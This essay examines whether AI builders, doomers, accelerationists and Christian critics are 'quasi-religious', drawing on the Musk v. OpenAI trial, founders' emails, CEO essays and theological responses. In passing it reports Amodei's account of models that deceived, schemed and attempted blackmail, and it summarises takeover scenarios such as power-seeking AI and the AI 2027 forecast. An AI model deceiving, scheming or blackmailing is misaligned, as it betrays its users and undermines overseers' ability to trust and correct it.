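In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao calls the movement quasi-religious because there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so people who are sure of it must be relying on belief. But Sutskever had reasons to think it could be built, including the recent success of neural networks and the growth of computing power. These didn't prove that AGI was coming, but company founders often have to act before they have proof.

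Hao makes a stronger case when she asks what happens after AGI arrives. A researcher told her that everything would then become perfect, so she asked how AGI would feed people who had no food. He suggested that it would create trillions of dollars and that "we" could hand out cash, and she asked who would hand it out. He believed in this perfect future without having worked out how people would reach it, which is closer to faith than anything in Sutskever's email.

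### Altman and Hassabis

Hao opens her book with a 2013 blog post in which Altman quotes a saying that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and the most successful create religions. He adds that the best founders set out to make something close to a religion and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Altman wrote the post two years before OpenAI existed, as advice about startups, and credited the saying to Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft. He meant that founders need a mission people can believe in. Hao thinks he later applied the lesson. Google had more money and a head start, so OpenAI needed something else to attract researchers, and it offered them a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. On this account, the researchers had to believe in the mission for it to attract them, whether or not Altman believed in it himself.

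In 2023 Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky". He was explaining the business, and said in the same interview that he hoped to raise more money from Microsoft. The sky is presumably the cloud, where customers rent the product. When Tucker Carlson asked him in 2025 whether he found anything divine in AI, Altman said no, but added that he believed something bigger was going on than physics can explain. So he seems open to the existence of a god, but doesn't think he is building one.

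OpenAI officially defines AGI in economic rather than religious terms, as systems that outperform people at "economically valuable work". Hao reads this definition as a plan to automate people's jobs. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

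Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described his goal as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind has made a start on the second part, though it sounds like something a god would offer. Its AlphaFold system predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and biologists can compare these predictions with experiments. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

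Hassabis is also interested in ultimate reality. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that he saw AI as a tool for understanding the universe, including time and consciousness. Physicists, philosophers and religious thinkers all ask about these subjects, though Blumenberg might say that Hassabis inherited his questions from Christianity. Hassabis wants AI to help people find the answers, so he is treating it more as a scientific instrument than as a god.

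### Money and control

In 2017 Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was considering whether to let Musk take over or raise money without him. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in his private journal. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read the line aloud in a federal court in Oakland in May 2026. Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left by then and other reports say 2017.

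Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in none of his own money. In 2015 he had told a potential donor that he would give $100,000, but he never did. According to Local News Matters, he explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and he conceded that he had not.

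SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that Brockman called his pay "secondary to the mission" and said that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign OpenAI would ever make money. He also pointed out that the nonprofit has a stake worth as much as $200 billion. He may well have cared about the mission, but he was also thinking about a billion dollars before OpenAI showed any sign of making money.

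The founders' emails show a similar mixture of motives. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman to call off a deal they had nearly accepted. They admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They also told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk had feared Hassabis would create.

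They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk broke off the talks that day, and in the published emails Altman replied only that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. After nearly two years of working with Altman, two of his co-founders could not tell what motivated him, so outsiders who infer his motives from his blog should be modest about their conclusions.

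Musk's motives were no simpler. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wanted majority ownership and full control, said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. This is his opponents' account, and they chose which papers to publish. But in one of his own emails he said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that to change quickly. Musk apparently cared more about Mars than AGI, and Brockman wondered in his journal why he would not give up Mars if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything.

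Money explains less about Altman. He told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers pointed instead to OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman partly owned, including Helion and the chip startup Cerebras.

Competition gives all of them a reason to hurry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Musk that the first companies to build AGI could control most of the world's economic activity, so each company feels it has to compete. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was working on AGI.

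The court never decided whose account was right. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

The passages from the journal and emails that came out around the trial are about money, control, computers and the danger of the wrong person getting AGI first. They also show that the founders took AGI seriously in private. Brockman and Sutskever told the others that if the project succeeded, their negotiation would prove to be the highest-stakes conversation the world had seen. None of the passages mention worship, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had religious aims, because the lawyers were fighting over a charity's money and had no reason to look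 for it. The founders also nearly broke up the company over who would control AGI, and it would be strange to try to own something they thought of as a god.

### Do the companies explain the rhetoric?

AI leaders sound alike even though their motives differ widely. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same four rhetorical moves in two essays published within weeks of each other in 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essays share these moves even though Altman's is about a thousand words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times longer and sounds like science.

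Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype before making very large predictions. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts an end to most diseases. They also present AGI as where history was already heading. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment in three words, "deep learning worked". When they admit risks, they soon return to the benefits. They make companies like their own seem necessary for a good future, but don't mention revenue, investors or competitors.

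OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with good reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that their shared rhetoric comes at least partly from their position. Both are building a very powerful technology with little regulation while the public is suspicious of their motives, so they need a story in which they are the right people to build it. He doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. He thinks such essays are more than marketing, because a chief executive who writes as the steward of humanity's future is helping to create that role for himself. This goes further than Geraci's point that promises of salvation bring in funding, since it means the job could shape what a leader wants.

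Two essays are not much evidence for this. Altman's came first, so it could have influenced Amodei's, and both men were writing for much the same readers. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity. He also puts Altman's single sentence about risk and Amodei's long list of reservations in the same category, so it isn't clear what a chief executive could write that would not fit his scheme. And Kurzweil was describing intelligent machines as the next stage of history in the 1990s, long before he worked at Google.

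Even if Barkett is right about the rhetoric, we can't infer from it what Altman or Amodei wants. A sincere believer, a cynical salesman, or someone who went from one to the other could write the same essay. It helps to look at what a leader wrote before he had a company to defend. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He already thought the stakes were enormous before he ran an AI company, but running one may help explain why he sounded so much more cheerful by 2024.

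## Why do rival camps call each other religious, and does the charge settle anything?

People who fear AI are called religious as often as people who want to build it. When critics say this of people who fear AI, they usually mean those who believe in AI doom, the view that superintelligence is likely to kill or disempower humanity. Other critics say it of people who want AI sooner, and some Christians make their own versions of the charge.

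### The charge against people who fear AI

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that worry about AI risk had turned into a cult, and he compared it to apocalypse cults throughout Western history. He was arguing against regulation, and calling the worry a cult could make readers distrust the people who wanted AI regulated.

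Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also complains of people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a footnote he connects this with his earlier complaint about prophets of salvation. But he thinks the danger is real, and he asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would assess the appearance of 50 million geniuses in a data center.

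Amodei also objects to predictions of AI doom for a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with religion. The usual argument is that an AI trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, so it will seek power everywhere and push humans aside. He replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He still worries that one of those characters could be dangerous. In his own essay, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and says that passing the test will depend on "our spirit and our soul", so even people who object to religious language evidently find it easy to use.

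The strongest evidence for the charge comes from the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) calls him the prophet and describes his Harry Potter fan fiction, which drew many readers to rationalism, as the gospel. According to Point of View, the Catholic theologian Ilia Delio told the journalist Cade Metz that "religion is text and story and ritual" and that the Rationalists have all three. Sutskever's burning of an effigy would also count as ritual. *The cult of AI armageddon* (Stock, 2026) relies more on Anthropic's funding from effective altruists, but rich people with shared opinions fund many things, most of which aren't cults.

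An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares AI doom to past prophecies, using a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. Any such list will contain only failed predictions of human extinction, however large the danger is, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Most of the claims on this list also come from religious traditions, and an argument about how machines learn should be judged separately.

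Yudkowsky objected to this kind of comparison in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), because people use it to end a discussion. He argues that past cases are a good guide to how long your Christmas shopping will take, since one Christmas is much like another, but that for something new, the answer depends on which past cases you choose. If you group AI with failed prophecies, you will expect it to come to nothing, but if you compare it to a cleverer species arriving on the continent, you will conclude that we should be frightened. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he says he is not religious, and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops", and move on.

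If the case for AI doom rests on arguments instead of revelation, people should be able to check those arguments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this can't be done. The three have an interest in the answer, because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world.

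In the autumn of 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-time sceptic of AI doom, to a public debate. Alexander was tired of hearing that people like him were paranoid, or worried only because they were male. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and apologized for any offence. He said he was attacking an idea, not a person, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

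Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered the charge by citing Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 the two had argued over whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander said they would and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Alexander, though accused of cultishness, made the better forecast about whether AI would keep getting smarter.

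That is only one premise of the argument. Another is that AI systems are hard to control, and there is evidence for this too, since Amodei reports that models have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail. The last step, that intelligent, hard-to-control AI would kill everyone, is much harder to test. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) mocks *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. The detail makes the forecast easy to mock, but it also lets readers check the earlier steps as the years pass. Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, which is alarming but allows a greater chance of being wrong than prophets usually do.

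### The charge against people who want speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it in religious terms himself. *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* quotes him calling e/acc "a form of spirituality" and a "meta-religion" compatible with many existing religions. He hopes it can fill a "religion-shaped void", almost the same words Torres used about transhumanism after leaving that movement.

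Supporters of e/acc half-jokingly call their deity the thermodynamic god, and some of the idea is real physics. Living things stay ordered by taking in concentrated energy and giving off heat. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, a process that releases heat Q is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The physicist Jeremy England built on this result to argue that matter driven by an outside energy source will, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He hoped this might help explain how life began.

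The founders of e/acc extend this to civilizations, which they think tend to become larger and smarter because that lets them use more energy. England's work doesn't establish this speculation about history. The founders call the tendency the "will of the universe", but this is a metaphor, since thermodynamics doesn't involve intentions. Their creed is that people ought to help the process along, which doesn't follow from the physics. A forest fire also dissipates energy quickly, but that isn't a reason to start one. And if thermodynamics guaranteed the outcome, people wouldn't need to promote it.

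Andreessen shares this interest, and discusses the thermodynamic roots of e/acc in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). In October 2023, four months after calling the other side a cult, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which sentence after sentence begins "We believe". In *Vibe-coding Religion*, Bianchi finds a god in the manifesto (the "techno-capital machine"), a devil (a list of enemies that includes sustainability and risk management) and saints. The saints come from Andreessen's own heading, "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", under which, in place of citations, he lists people to read, including John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

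Andreessen uses the phrase "we believe", which appears in party platforms as well as creeds. Some of the beliefs he lists are ordinary economic claims that an economist could test, such as that technology drives growth and growth raises living standards. Calling AI "our Philosopher's Stone" is a rhetorical flourish, and he also says that he is not a utopian. He comes closest to a creed when he says that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI down amounts to murder because AI would have saved lives. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind about either claim.

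Critics sometimes supply part of the resemblance to religion themselves. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, says the AI boom rests on "cult-like beliefs" and describes AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Such beings would resemble gods, but a system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without being omnipotent or feeling anything. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, takes Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a vision of the lion lying down with the lamb. It may be such a vision, or it may be salesmanship, as Kahn also suggests, but the prediction can be checked in 2036.

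### Christian versions of the charge

The investor Peter Thiel thinks his opponents may be helping the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition comes before the end of the world. He is a Christian himself, so he can hardly object to them for being religious. He gave a series of closed-door lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025, according to *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026), and by October 2026 he had taken them to Nashville.

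In the New Testament, Paul warns that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel expects the Antichrist to take power by offering that to people terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI. Stopping a dangerous technology everywhere requires a government with power everywhere, and Thiel thinks such a government would halt progress and never give the power back. *EA as Antichrist*, an explanation of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that he sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. Thiel has said that the Antichrist probably presents himself as a great philanthropist, even an effective altruist. He named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type in lectures whose recordings the *Washington Post* obtained.

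The political half of this argument doesn't depend on the Bible. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on training the largest models, with air strikes on illegal data centers if necessary, and it is reasonable to ask who would enforce the ban and who would control the enforcers. But countries have limited nuclear testing by treaty without forming a world government. The theological half weakens the argument. If the Antichrist comes offering safety from a real danger, then a sincere person with good evidence about AI looks as suspicious as a liar, and warning people can never count in that person's favor.

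Thiel's fellow believers are divided over his focus on the Antichrist. Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir with him, wrote an essay called *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Members of the Catholic clergy have criticized Thiel, according to National Memo's *Church Leaders Rebuke Far-Right Billionaire Thiel Over Obsession With 'The Antichrist'* (2026). Poulos (2026) also objects in *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*.

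The Vatican is more worried about how people will treat AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by its offices for doctrine and culture in January 2025, warns that putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols, which the Psalms mock for having mouths that cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seem to. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since people made it and trained it on human work. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV, who was elected that May, said that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. He asked the builders of AI to use moral judgment in their work, but has not told anyone to stop building.

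None of this requires anyone at an AI company to have a religious motive. In the Book of Acts, a silversmith called Demetrius, who makes shrines of the goddess Artemis, starts a riot against Paul. He complains first that Paul's preaching is bad for business, and then mentions the honor of the goddess. The shrines were idols whether he cared more about his business or the goddess. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026), who is Amodei's chief of staff and has met many AI researchers, says that they joke at parties about "building God" and that nobody she has met means it literally. The Vatican could accept everything she says and still maintain its warning.

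Protestant pastors are also hearing from worried congregations. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) describes Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, telling his church of about 150 people that "AI wants to be God". He meant the machine's ambitions, not its makers'. Hutchinson also says forecasts of doom make people think the preacher must have been right.

The technology industry is also less secular than these arguments often assume. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that ordinary tech workers are turning to Christianity, partly for answers to questions AI has raised and partly for networking.

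### Does the resemblance make a belief false?

Nearly everyone in this dispute, except the Christians, is proud of being rational. People who call an opponent religious are saying that he believes what he needs to believe, and they avoid having to examine his evidence. The charge is also easy to make, because anyone who expects AI to change everything will sound a little like the Book of Revelation. Torres would say the camps sound alike because they share a faith.

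Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. The belief that AI could kill everyone, or save everyone, resembles religious beliefs about the end of the world.
2. Those religious beliefs were false.
3. So the belief about AI is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because two beliefs can be alike without being wrong for the same reason. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by 1844 because he had calculated the date from the Book of Daniel. His mistake was to think that Daniel contained the date, and nobody forecasts AI that way. Religious language also doesn't show that a technology will fail. Robert Oppenheimer had John Donne's religious poems in mind when he named the first nuclear test Trinity, and the bomb worked.

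A weaker version of the inference is easier to defend. Perhaps beliefs that resemble religious ones usually come from hope and fear, so we should start out doubting them. That is fair when the resemblance is all we know. Once we can examine the reasons for a belief, they are much better evidence than the resemblance, although people judge reasons badly enough that a little extra suspicion may still be sensible.

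Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction also shows where the resemblance is weak. In an apocalypse, the dead rise, the wicked get what they deserve, and the believers are proved right. If AI kills everyone, the good will die too, and nobody will be left to acknowledge that Yudkowsky was right. Miller's followers looked forward to the end, whereas people who fear extinction want to prevent it. These differences are a better defense of the fear of extinction than of the hope for paradise, which Moynihan himself traces to the Christian millennium. Some people expect either paradise or extinction, depending on whether we get AI right, which is much closer to a last judgment.

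The resemblance to religion is still a useful warning that someone may be more certain than the evidence allows. Religious movements have often kept their confidence after a prophecy failed, trusted a founder over an argument, or treated doubt as a moral failing. People can do the same with AI, and we can check for each of these habits separately. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares express little doubt in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Andreessen expresses about as little when he calls delay murder.

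Willingness to change one's mind counts against the charge of being religious. According to Religion News Service, Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. He now wants to stop that work. The change doesn't prove that he was following the evidence, since people also convert from one faith to another, but he has published his reasons for anyone to read.
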